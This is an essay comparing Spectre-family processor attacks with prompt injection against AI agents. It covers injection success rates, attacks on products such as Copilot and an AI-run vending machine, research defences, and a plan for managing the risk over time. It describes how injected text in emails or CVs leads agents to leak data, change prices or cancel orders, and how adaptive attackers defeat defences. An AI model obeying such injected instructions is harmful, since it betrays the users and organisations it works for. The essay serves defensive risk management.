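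Intel's announcement doesn't mention these difficulties, though they would have been a better argument than the two it gives. The Hacker News checked the guidance Intel relied on and found nothing in it about interrupts. Intel also says it has observed no attacks, but that covers only what it has noticed so far. Intel's decision is defensible while nobody has shown a leak on its chips, but the announcement would have been more useful to customers if Intel had said what evidence would change that decision.

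### Has anybody used Spectre on a real victim?

Almost nine years after researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, there seems to be no well-documented public case of someone using this kind of attack to steal data from a real victim, even though researchers have published many working examples and Trujillo and Yan's code is also public.

The lack of publicly known attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because victims probably don't notice most of them. These attacks read memory without changing any files, and the victim's software keeps running normally. If a thief later logs in with a stolen password, the login looks the same whether the password came from Spectre or from a phishing email. If each successful theft had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that fifty thefts all stayed secret (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). The 1% is invented, but if the real chance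 is that low, quite a few attacks could happen over several years without any becoming public.

The effort these attacks take is a better reason to think they are rare. An attacker has to get code onto the right machine and adapt the attack to its processor and software. Anyone who can do that can often find an easier way in, such as an ordinary bug that the owner hasn't patched. This argument is weakest for a well-funded intelligence agency with one valuable target on a shared server, and such an agency is also the attacker least likely to get caught.

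Operators can gather more direct evidence by looking for attacks. Cloudflare, for example, built a detector for signs of Spectre in its customers' scripts. If a provider ran a good detector for years and found nothing, that would be some evidence that attacks weren't happening. Intel's statement is much weaker evidence because Intel doesn't explain how it looked, or whether it could have seen an attack on a customer's machine.

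### The rates that OpenAI publishes

AI developers admit that prompt injection remains unsolved. In its 2025 post about hardening the Atlas browser agent, OpenAI compared the problem to scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The company now also publishes success rates in its system cards, which describe each model's safety testing.

The attacks in these tests come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives those for its successor as OpenAI's top model. The results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models that ChatGPT users received in October, come from 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI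 reports the share of attacks that each model resisted, such as 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol on indirect injections, but the table shows the share that succeeded.

| Model | Results from | Indirect injections that succeeded | Direct injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 3.77% | About 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.21% | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 2.87% | 0.01% |
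| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | 4.20% | 0.21% |

Indirect injections succeeded far more often than direct ones against every model. The victim of an indirect injection is often the user, which matters when deciding who bears the risk. Indirect injections worked about 14 times as often on GPT-6 Sol as on Astra, and most often on Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT.

The table is less reliable as a record of progress. GPT-5.6 Luna had a rate of 2.94% in August, lower than GPT-6 Luna's 4.20%, although OpenAI describes GPT-6 Luna as a substantial improvement on its predecessor. Perhaps the attacks had become stronger between the two tests. For other safety tests, OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable. It has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. The models in the table are no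 longer OpenAI's newest, since it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

### From one attempt to a hundred

A success rate of 2.87% sounds low, but an attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose that every attempt on GPT-6 Sol has a 2.87% chance of success, regardless of what happened in the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.9713, so the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

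1 − 0.9713ⁿ

For 10 attempts this comes to about 25%, and for 100 attempts about 95%.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. If 2.87% of the tasks people give the model were completely vulnerable and the rest completely safe, the average success rate would still be 2.87%. But an attacker who made 100 attempts on one randomly chosen task would also succeed only 2.87% of the time, because every attempt on a safe task would fail. So the same published rate could mean a 3% risk or a 95% risk after 100 attempts, even if the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts.

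Test results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, fall between these extremes. An article by SuperAlign reports Anthropic's own tests of an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the measured rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In some scenarios, evidently nothing the attacker tried worked. A coding agent limited to a few tools resisted all 200 attempts with or without the safeguards, so the kind of agent mattered more than the safeguards did.

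Learning helps the attacker, who can abandon wordings that fail and improve those that nearly work. The defender can also respond, for example by blocking a sender after several suspicious emails.

Attacks on different people are also linked, because wording that works against a model in one inbox may well work against the same model in thousands of others. A company could therefore have no losses for months and then a great many in one day. Its average loss might look acceptable even if it could not accept the losses from that day.

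### Why a benchmark rate is not a field rate

The attack success rate measured in a test depends heavily on who or what writes the attacks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI ran this comparison in a copy of the arena from an earlier public competition. Using only human testers would have made the same models look much safer.

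OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, so they may resist GPT-Red better than they resist other attackers. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a test with 1,810 attacks from its own arena. Over 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated a success rate of 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. If attempts are treated as independent, OpenAI's internal rates would imply about 44% and 3%. Astra was also the safer model in Gray Swan's test, but the improvement was about threefold, compared with 18-fold in OpenAI's own test.

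Even a perfect benchmark couldn't show how many attacks will arrive, because every attempt in a benchmark is an attack, while most real emails are harmless. Suppose a company's assistants read a million emails a day and one in 100,000 contains an injection. That makes ten attacks a day, and at a 2.87% success rate, about two would succeed each week. If attackers sent a hundred times as many, about 200 would succeed each week, even though the model would be equally robust. The company therefore can't estimate its losses from the benchmark alone.

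An attack that succeeds in a test may also do no harm in practice, because another layer of defense may stop the action or the stolen data may be worthless. But an attacker who picks targets carefully could do more damage than we would expect from the average.

### Attacks on agents in use

Outsiders have repeatedly made prompt injection work on real products. In 2026, Microsoft patched the SearchLeak and CoSnitch weaknesses in Copilot, a year after EchoLeak. OpenAI has also used GPT-Red to attack a working AI-run vending machine in its office. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red changed the machine's prices and cancelled other customers' orders. These were tests by researchers, so they are good evidence that the attacks work outside a benchmark but poor evidence of how often criminals use them.

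Some agents have resisted attacks well. In a challenge Willison describes, people tried 6,000 times to make an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret, and nobody succeeded. The emails cost the agent's owner $500 in model use, and their volume got a Google account suspended, so an attack on this scale would also be hard to miss.

A quieter attack might go unnoticed. An agent that follows an injected instruction can still finish the user's task and give a normal answer, and few users will read a long log of everything it did. But there is a log, whereas a Spectre attack leaves almost no trace in ordinary records. David C advises companies to record enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean keeping all of the model's inputs and outputs as well as its tool use. Failed tool calls are especially worth investigating because an attacker will probably need several tries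 to succeed. A company that reviews such logs for a year and finds no sign of an attack has some evidence that none succeeded.

The two kinds of attack differ mainly in how much skill they take and how often people have seen them used. Trujillo and Yan had to hit a gap that typically lasts tens of nanoseconds. The job applicant in David C's example only had to add a sentence to a CV, and the customer who got a chatbot to sell a car for $1 needed no technical knowledge. Chip makers can therefore reasonably count the difficulty of an attack as part of their protection, but most AI developers can't.

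This difference may be shrinking. The best models now resist simple injections, so attacking them takes more skill, while AI could make processor attacks easier. OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The claim isn't specifically about processors, but if it extends to them, the lack of a completed attack on Intel's chips will become a weaker reason for leaving them unpatched.

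### How OpenAI justified releasing dots

In September 2026, OpenAI launched agents called dots, which run continuously, read a user's email and other messages, and act without waiting for a request. They are unusually exposed to injection, and OpenAI explained in an appendix to the Astra card why it released them anyway.

OpenAI first ran 100 simulations. In each one, a dot received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red revised a single email after each failure, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

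If the 16,600 emails were independent trials, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.02%. But each group of 166 went to the same dot in the same simulation, and all the emails came from one attacker, which may have favoured a few strategies. It is more cautious to count 100 simulations without a successful attack, which is compatible with a dot falling for at least one attack in about 3% of such simulations.

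People also tried to hijack dots while posing as colleagues or online services, and their early tests revealed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its rules on confirmation and retested some of the scenarios. It knew that some vulnerabilities remained but judged that "deployment is appropriate given the conditions required to exploit them". The attacks usually took a lot of preparation, were often hard to reproduce, and needed either advanced techniques or a user who had given the dot very broad permission.

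This statement is more informative than Intel's because OpenAI gives the evidence for its decision and admits that the testers found weaknesses. But OpenAI's reasoning depends on attacks remaining difficult, and once one person's working method is public, anyone can use it. The reasoning also depends partly on users, who may give a dot broad permission because they want it to work on its own.

OpenAI is clearer about who approves some risks than others. For GPT-6 Sol and Luna's safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided. On the injection risk in dots, OpenAI writes only that "we believe" deployment is appropriate. A successful attack would mainly harm the user and anyone whose private messages were in the inbox. A company that gives dots to its staff needs to decide for itself whether to accept the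 risk, because OpenAI can't know what is in those inboxes or how much harm a leak would do.

### When the remaining risk is too high

David C wants risk owners in each organisation to understand that no product will remove the risk of prompt injection. They have to manage it through how they design, build and run the system, and should distrust anyone selling a tool that claims to "stop" it. If a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C concludes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

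To apply this rule, the owner should first assume that an attacker gains full use of the model's tools. If the resulting harm would be intolerable, the owner can remove tools until it would be tolerable. If the system is no longer useful without those tools, it shouldn't use a language model. A tool that summarises public reviews passes this test easily, but a hospital system that changes drug doses according to the letters it receives fails, however well its model scores on a benchmark.

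Willison was impressed by the 6,000 failed attempts but still advises against any production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. His rule is simpler to apply than David C's, and it works well for payments and deletions. Taken literally, it would also exclude most assistants that read private email, because a leak can't be reversed. David C's version allows a small chance of leaking something unimportant, which seems right for an ordinary office, but it relies on the owner being honest about what is in the files.

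The owner should also consider what the model would replace. A clerk who processes invoices sometimes falls for a fake one, so a model that occasionally does the same might be no worse. But different clerks make different mistakes, while copies of one model may all accept the same fake invoice. The owner should therefore compare how much could go wrong on the worst day as well as on an average one.

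The table gives a statement of risk for each of two cases. The first is a shared server with a Zen 2 processor and no patch against Trujillo and Yan's attack. The second is an office email assistant based on GPT-6 Sol, with a fixed plan and a rule that it may send files only to people who already have access to them.

| Question | Unpatched shared server | Office email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who could attack? | Any customer who can run code on the server | Anyone who can send the user an email |
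| What would they gain? | Other customers' secrets, read very slowly | A misleading reply sent in the user's name |
| How often would it succeed? | Half the time in the researchers' hands; no known use by criminals | 2.87% of injections in OpenAI's test; unknown in the field |
| Who bears the loss? | The other customers, then the provider | The user, the employer and whoever relies on the reply |
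| Who should approve it? | The provider's head of security | The manager responsible for the work, advised by the security team |
| What is the sensible decision? | Install the patch | Accept the risk for routine replies, and require approval for any that commit the company to something |

The server's owner has an easy decision because a patch exists, but the assistant's owner has to accept some risk or give up the assistant. That owner should record which model and tools the decision covers, because accepting the risk of a misleading reply doesn't mean accepting the risk of a fraudulent payment if someone later connects the assistant to the company's bank account.

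## Planning for a response that lasts years

A decision to accept a risk goes out of date when someone finds a new way to attack the weakness or the company changes the product. Chip makers have been revising their responses to Spectre for almost nine years, and AI developers have been working on prompt injection for four. Neither group is close to finishing, so a company with a weakness in its product's design has to plan for years of work as well as the first emergency.

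### Warnings before Spectre

Allison Randal of the University of Cambridge traces the history of the problem in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*. Engineers worked out the main techniques of out-of-order and speculative execution between the 1960s and the 1980s. In their papers, they measured speed and hardly considered security. In the mid-1990s, Paul Kocher showed that the time a computer takes to decrypt messages can reveal the whole secret key, and briefly mentioned that the cache affects this timing. In 2005, Colin Percival extracted keys from cache timing alone, and also discussed the risks of combining caches with speculative execution and with running two programs on one core. Randal thinks Percival identified the essential parts of Spectre and Meltdown more than a decade early.

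The right warning is easier to pick out afterwards than at the time. Neither Percival nor Anders Fogh, who raised the same possibility in 2017, had a working attack on speculative execution. But nobody at the chip makers seems to have had the job of rechecking such warnings every few years to see whether the attacks had become practical.

### The assumption behind each fix

Researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown in 2017, and software patches followed in January 2018 after a seven-month embargo. Intel announced its first desktop chips with hardware protection in October 2018. Meltdown worked because designers assumed that nothing outside the processor could observe the traces of discarded instructions. The lasting fix was to check permissions before letting any instruction use the data.

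The fixes for the second version of Spectre have needed repeated repairs. Each relied on an assumption about how the processor predicts branches, and researchers later showed the assumption was wrong.

| Year | Attack | Assumption that failed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Spectre-RSB | Attackers can't mistrain the record of returns, which retpolines rely on | Operating systems fill the record with harmless entries |
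| 2022 | Branch History Injection | Keeping programs' branch destinations apart from the kernel's is enough | Linux limited who can load code into the kernel, and later began clearing the branch history too |
| 2022 | Retbleed | Returns are safer to predict than other branches | Linux removes false predictions before returns on AMD chips and restricts prediction on Intel chips |
| 2023 | Inception | Instructions that the processor later discards can't plant new false predictions | Linux added a protected return routine for AMD chips, and newer chips also got microcode |
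| 2025 | Self-training attacks | The kernel won't mistrain itself | Intel issued microcode and Linux developers changed the kernel |
| 2025 | VMScape | Protecting the host's kernel also protects the program that runs a virtual machine | Linux clears the record of branch destinations before that program continues |

Researchers later defeated some of the fixes. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) describes two attacks that bypass Arm's fixes for Branch History Injection by altering the branch history indirectly, although they depend heavily on how the victim's code is written. In 2026, Trujillo and Yan defeated the protected return routine from 2023. The attacks have also become more realistic. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* notes that earlier research on virtual machines assumed the attacker had already installed malware on the host, while VMScape was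 designed to work without it.

*SpecIBT* (2026) attributes many of these failures to "unclear and overly optimistic assumptions", along with coding mistakes and poor trade-offs between security and speed. Retbleed is a good example. By 2019, operating systems were already refilling the record of returns to keep retpolines effective on some Intel chips, but Retbleed showed that this wasn't enough. Anyone who had kept a list of what retpolines depended on would have had good reason to test this before 2022.

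### Branch Target Reuse

*Branch Target Reuse*, published in September 2026 by the Dutch research group VUSec, describes an attack on just-in-time compilers. These translate a program into machine code while it runs, and browsers, language runtimes and the Linux kernel all contain one. They often delete old machine code and put new code in the same place. The processor makes sure that the deleted code never officially runs again, but its predictions about that code may remain. If they do, the processor can briefly jump to where the old code began, which may now be in the middle of the new code.

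Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports that a new variant of Spectre v2 affects chips from all three makers. On modern Intel chips, researchers used it to read kernel memory at eight bytes per second despite every enabled mitigation, and found the hash of the administrator's password.

The hardware makers replied that software can already clear old predictions and should do so. Linux developers now clear them on every core when the kernel reuses such memory for a new program, and they discourage this reuse. Oracle has also protected GraalVM, its language runtime. VUSec built only a partial demonstration in Firefox, but noted that the browser has not fully deployed site isolation, so different tabs can still share a process.

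The hardware makers are right that the tool exists, but their answer requires everyone who writes a just-in-time compiler to know about it, and past experience with the tool is discouraging. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* reports that almost no ordinary programs use it to protect themselves from one another, even among those that handle passwords and run with full privileges. Chrome was the only exception the researcher had seen. The tool also had a flaw, which Intel fixed in microcode.

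### A new family of chips with the old weakness

RISC-V is an open instruction set, so any company can design chips that use it. Many people thought the RISC-V chips on sale were too simple to be vulnerable to Spectre. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) tested all the commercially available out-of-order designs, SiFive's P550 and T-Head's Xuantie C910 and C920, and found them vulnerable to a range of Spectre attacks. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that these attacks included all the major variants, and that on the C910 the researchers could read any kernel memory, at 338 bytes per second.

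Compilers, operating systems and applications mostly lacked mitigations for RISC-V, and the instruction set has no speculation barrier. As a stopgap, the researchers identified existing instructions that happen to stop speculation. Linux developers have accepted several of their patches, and SC Media reports that SiFive and T-Head are responding.

FOSDEM's *How Secure Are Commercial RISC-V CPUs?*, the summary of a conference talk, calls RISC-V a "clean slate" and asks whether its designers will repeat old mistakes. On this evidence, some already have, at least eight years after Spectre became public. Designers also can't simply copy existing defences to RISC-V. According to *ProcReverser* (2026), Gerlach and colleagues showed that both the conditions for an attack and the effectiveness of a mitigation vary between RISC-V processors, so someone has to test each chip.

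### Randal's case against the chip makers

Randal argues that the industry has kept adding old mitigations that slow computers down and protect against only some variants, while researchers have proposed faster and more thorough designs. If this continues, future processors will get slower with each added mitigation and still be vulnerable.

The early software fixes look bad in Randal's account. Speculative load hardening slowed programs by 36% when it was new. Researchers found a leak in it, and their strengthened version raised the slowdown to 127%. Two years later they found another leak, and the next version slowed programs by 165%. Applying retpolines everywhere slowed them by 152%. Randal prefers hardware that lets most speculation continue and delays only the instructions that could expose a secret, and cites designs with reported slowdowns as low as 5%.

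Randal also criticises the MIT measurements of falling overheads because they covered only a subset of mitigations that doesn't stop every variant. This objection is fair. Linux runs fast on new chips partly because it leaves some attacks unblocked by default.

Chip makers could reply, with good reason, that the same review shows many of the better designs to be slower or less secure than first reported. One had a reported slowdown of 6%, but an independent test measured 25% and found that part of the protection didn't work as intended. The slowdown figure for another rose from 14.5% to more than 44%. A third, designed to repair earlier schemes, was vulnerable to a new variant of Spectre. A company that had committed to one of these designs in 2020 might have spent years building a chip whose main defence was already broken. Randal accepts that no automatic design yet gives strong guarantees.

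Randal also suggests turning speculation off completely for sensitive work, for example in one virtual machine or a small region of code. The few papers that measured the effect of eliminating speculation found slowdowns comparable to those from other mitigations, but these slowdowns span a very wide range. A cloud provider would also have to persuade customers to accept a much slower machine as protection from an attack they have never experienced.

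Another possible reply is that chips are hard to change. Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) say in *dfence* that earlier designs required extensive hardware changes, which held back their adoption. They propose a single new instruction, with which a programmer marks a value that the processor must not pass on until it has finished guessing. On cryptographic programs, the instruction slowed a prototype chip by less than 1% on average, whereas the standard setting, which protects only against Spectre variant 4, caused slowdowns of up to 56%. The instruction covers the first version of Spectre and variant 4, and the researchers assume that other defences deal with the second version. Someone must also mark every such value correctly, although the researchers' software can check this for cryptographic code.

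Randal seems right that chip makers should have spent more on redesign and been more willing to retire old fixes, but seems less convincing in arguing that a better design was ready to use.

### Prompt injection since 2022

AI developers had early warnings too. Researchers described adversarial examples in image classifiers in 2013, and years of work on defences had not eliminated them by the time companies began connecting language models to other software. Willison named prompt injection in a blog post dated 12 September 2022, which *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) cites. Researchers described indirect prompt injection five months later.

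The main defences followed quickly. In 2024, developers began training models to give some sources priority over others and to respect markers around outside text. In 2025, they added better classifiers and systems such as CaMeL that restrict what an agent can do. That same year, Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attackers could beat twelve published defences. By 2026, leading companies were training their models against attacks that other models generate.

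*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the leading companies' models have become much harder to attack and models with downloadable weights lag well behind them, but prompt injection "remains largely unsolved".

The processor industry removed Meltdown from new chips within the first few years, but AI developers have not permanently closed any comparable part of their problem. However, the success rate of injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21% between two of OpenAI's top models a month apart, a faster improvement than any in the history of Spectre.

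### How quickly each side can change

A chip takes years to design, and customers then keep it for years. Trujillo and Yan's full attack in 2026 targeted a type of AMD chip that first went on sale in 2019. By contrast, a company that hosts its own AI model can replace it for every user within weeks.

However, fast replacement makes test results go out of date sooner. A chip's hardware stays the same while researchers study it, so their results remain useful for as long as anyone uses the chip. A new AI model may resist old attacks but be vulnerable to new ones, and a smaller model in the same family may do worse than its predecessor, so developers have to repeat their tests at every release.

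Developers release new versions of open-weight models quickly, but old versions can stay in use for a long time, as old chips do. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. Whether users switch depends on the attack. Someone who runs an email assistant on a downloaded model is a likely victim of prompt injection, so they have a good reason to update, but someone who wants help with a crime will keep the version that is easiest to jailbreak. Developers therefore have some hope of fixing an injection weakness after release, but they have to finish most of the work on jailbreaks beforehand.

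The repair could be quite small. The defence that Shilov and colleagues built for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, consists of 46,080 numbers. A developer could distribute these separately from the model, much as a chip maker issues microcode, but someone would still have to install them.

Companies also keep giving models more to do. If agents read 18 times as many malicious emails, because more people use them or they run all day, that would cancel out OpenAI's 18-fold improvement. Each successful attack may also do more harm if the agent has gained access to a bank account. Similarly, each new product line, such as RISC-V chips, can bring back a weakness that engineers have partly controlled elsewhere.

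### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow. Engineers had known about buffer overflows since the 1970s, and needed roughly three decades of layered defences to contain them. These included checks in software, a hardware rule that memory can't be both writable and executable, and eventually programming languages that prevent the mistake. If the comparison holds, research that may take a long time to reach products is worth funding.

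Pant and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply if the architecture stops untrusted text from influencing certain decisions. Researchers have tried to move models toward such an architecture, starting with how the models represent words.

Normally a token gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it comes from the user or from an attacker's web page. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the vectors of all tokens that arrive as data. The rotation turns each pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), so a pair that is (3, 5) when the token is in an instruction becomes (−5, 3) when it is in a document. The application's software decides which text to rotate, so an attacker can't avoid the rotation by imitating the markers around a user's request.

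The researchers then trained several small models on ordinary examples containing no attacks. To measure separation, they added an unrelated request to either the instructions or the data, and gave a model credit for obeying it only when it was in the instructions. Scores rose by 12 to 44 percentage points over models with ordinary markers. The average success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on the hardest. These attacks were fixed, and adaptive ones would probably succeed more often.

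Shilov and colleagues change attention instead of the vectors. Attention determines how much each token draws on the others, and a model computes it in many separate "heads". Some heads help the model follow instructions, while others do things like copying text. The team gave each head a set of adjustable gates, each for one kind of text. If a gate is set to *g*, the head multiplies its attention to that kind of text by σ(*g*), a number between 0 and 1, and then rescales all its attention so that the total is still 1.

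Suppose a head attends equally to the user's request and to an injected one, and its gate multiplies its attention to the injected request by 0.01. After rescaling, the user's request receives 1/1.01, or about 99%, of the attention. A head that copies text can keep its gate open, so the model can still quote the document.

The team tested two open models with an automated attacker that learns from its failures. The figures are the highest success rates any version of the attacker reached.

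| Model | No added defence | SecAlign training | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The gates also did little harm to the models' other abilities. On a general knowledge test with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 56% without a defence, 55% with the gates and 16% with SecAlign. When the team applied rotation to GPT-OSS for work as an agent, the model usually failed to produce usable tool calls and completed only 10% of the AgentDojo tasks.

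These results are very good, but the attacker trained directly against the gates rarely succeeded during training, so it had few successes to learn from. A better attacker might do more damage. The team also tried an attack that uses the model's internal calculations, which anyone can do with a downloaded model. It still succeeded on half the tasks and needed only about three times as much computing as against the unprotected model. On AgentDojo this came to roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per task, or about ten minutes at the 100 trillion operations a second that a single modern AI chip can do.

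The gates never close completely, because σ(*g*) is always above 0. Untrusted text can still reach every decision, so the impossibility theorem still applies. Closing the gates completely would give stronger protection, but the model could not then read a document to summarise it.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls separation a key research problem, "if attainable", but notes that false data, such as a wrong account number, can still mislead an agent that never obeys outside instructions. Separation also helps little when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in an email.

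Another approach is to enforce the separation outside the model. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues convert untrusted text into restricted types of data before an agent uses it. A number or a choice from a short list cannot contain an instruction. This method works with any model, whereas training a model to use separate channels may be impractical for companies that can only rent one, as *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out. A company that builds on someone else's model can adopt restricted types now and ask the developer what it is doing about the architecture.

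### A maintenance plan

The plan should first make one person responsible for the whole class of weakness. Individual teams will fix the reports that reach them, but without this person, nobody will notice when several reports share a cause. After Branch Target Reuse, the hardware makers considered the fix a job for software, and each software project had to work out its own exposure. The person responsible needs the authority to delay a product launch and should keep the job after the initial publicity ends.

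The owner's main tool is a record of variants. It should describe in general terms how each attack worked, which assumption the attack disproved and what the company changed. It should also list each mitigation with the assumption it relies on. An entry for an email assistant might read, "We assume that text in the user's own calendar comes from the user." When somebody shows that a stranger's invitation can put text there, the owner can search the record for every other product that relies on the same assumption.

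| Job | When to do it | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Update the record | After every credible report | Which assumption failed, and what else depends on it? |
| Retest the whole system | At each model release, and whenever an agent gets a new tool | How often does an attacker who knows the defences succeed? |
| Review old mitigations | Every year | What does each one still stop, and would we add it today? |
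| Review the redesign budget | Every year | Which change would let us remove the most mitigations? |

The owner should also test the model against new attacks even if the model hasn't changed, because attackers improve. For example, Cloudflare's engineers already had a detector for Spectre attacks, but they reassessed the risk in 2024 and 2025. They studied new ways to carry out the attack and added new defences (Cloudflare, 2026).

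A review of old mitigations should include the option of removing them. Prompt sandwiching, for example, does little against adaptive attackers, but it may still be worth keeping because it stops careless ones and has almost no downside. A defence that gave the same protection but blocked many legitimate requests would be hard to justify. Before removing a defence, the owner should test the system without it, since another layer may depend on it.

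The redesign budget has to be separate from the money for urgent fixes, or those fixes will use it up. A model developer would spend it on work on rotation, gates and whatever replaces them. A company that only builds applications could spend it on restricted data types, or on rewriting an agent so it no longer needs its most dangerous tool. Randal's history is a reason to fund several designs on a small scale, expecting some to fail, and to have outsiders attack each one before choosing.

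### Signs that the programme is failing

A few problems should worry the owner even if no attack has succeeded yet:

- **The same assumption fails twice.** The company fixed the reported case and didn't look for others.
- **A defence exists, but hardly anyone turns it on.** This happened with the tool for clearing branch predictions. The defence needs to be on by default, or easier to use.
- **New products launch without protections that older ones have.** RISC-V chips reached the market this way.
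- **Mitigations accumulate, and nobody can say what the oldest ones are for.**
- **The published success rate keeps falling, but only on attacks that the developer has already trained against.**
- **Suppliers and customers each say that the other should fix the problem.**
- **The redesign is always two years away.** Its staff are probably busy with urgent fixes.

New variants of a weakness do not by themselves mean the response has failed. Researchers were still finding them in processors in the ninth year after Spectre's publication, so a company that goes a year without finding any in its AI products should first check whether anyone was looking for them. Who finds the variants matters more. If outsiders report nearly all of the serious ones, the company's own testers need more time, better tools or more freedom to attack products before launch.
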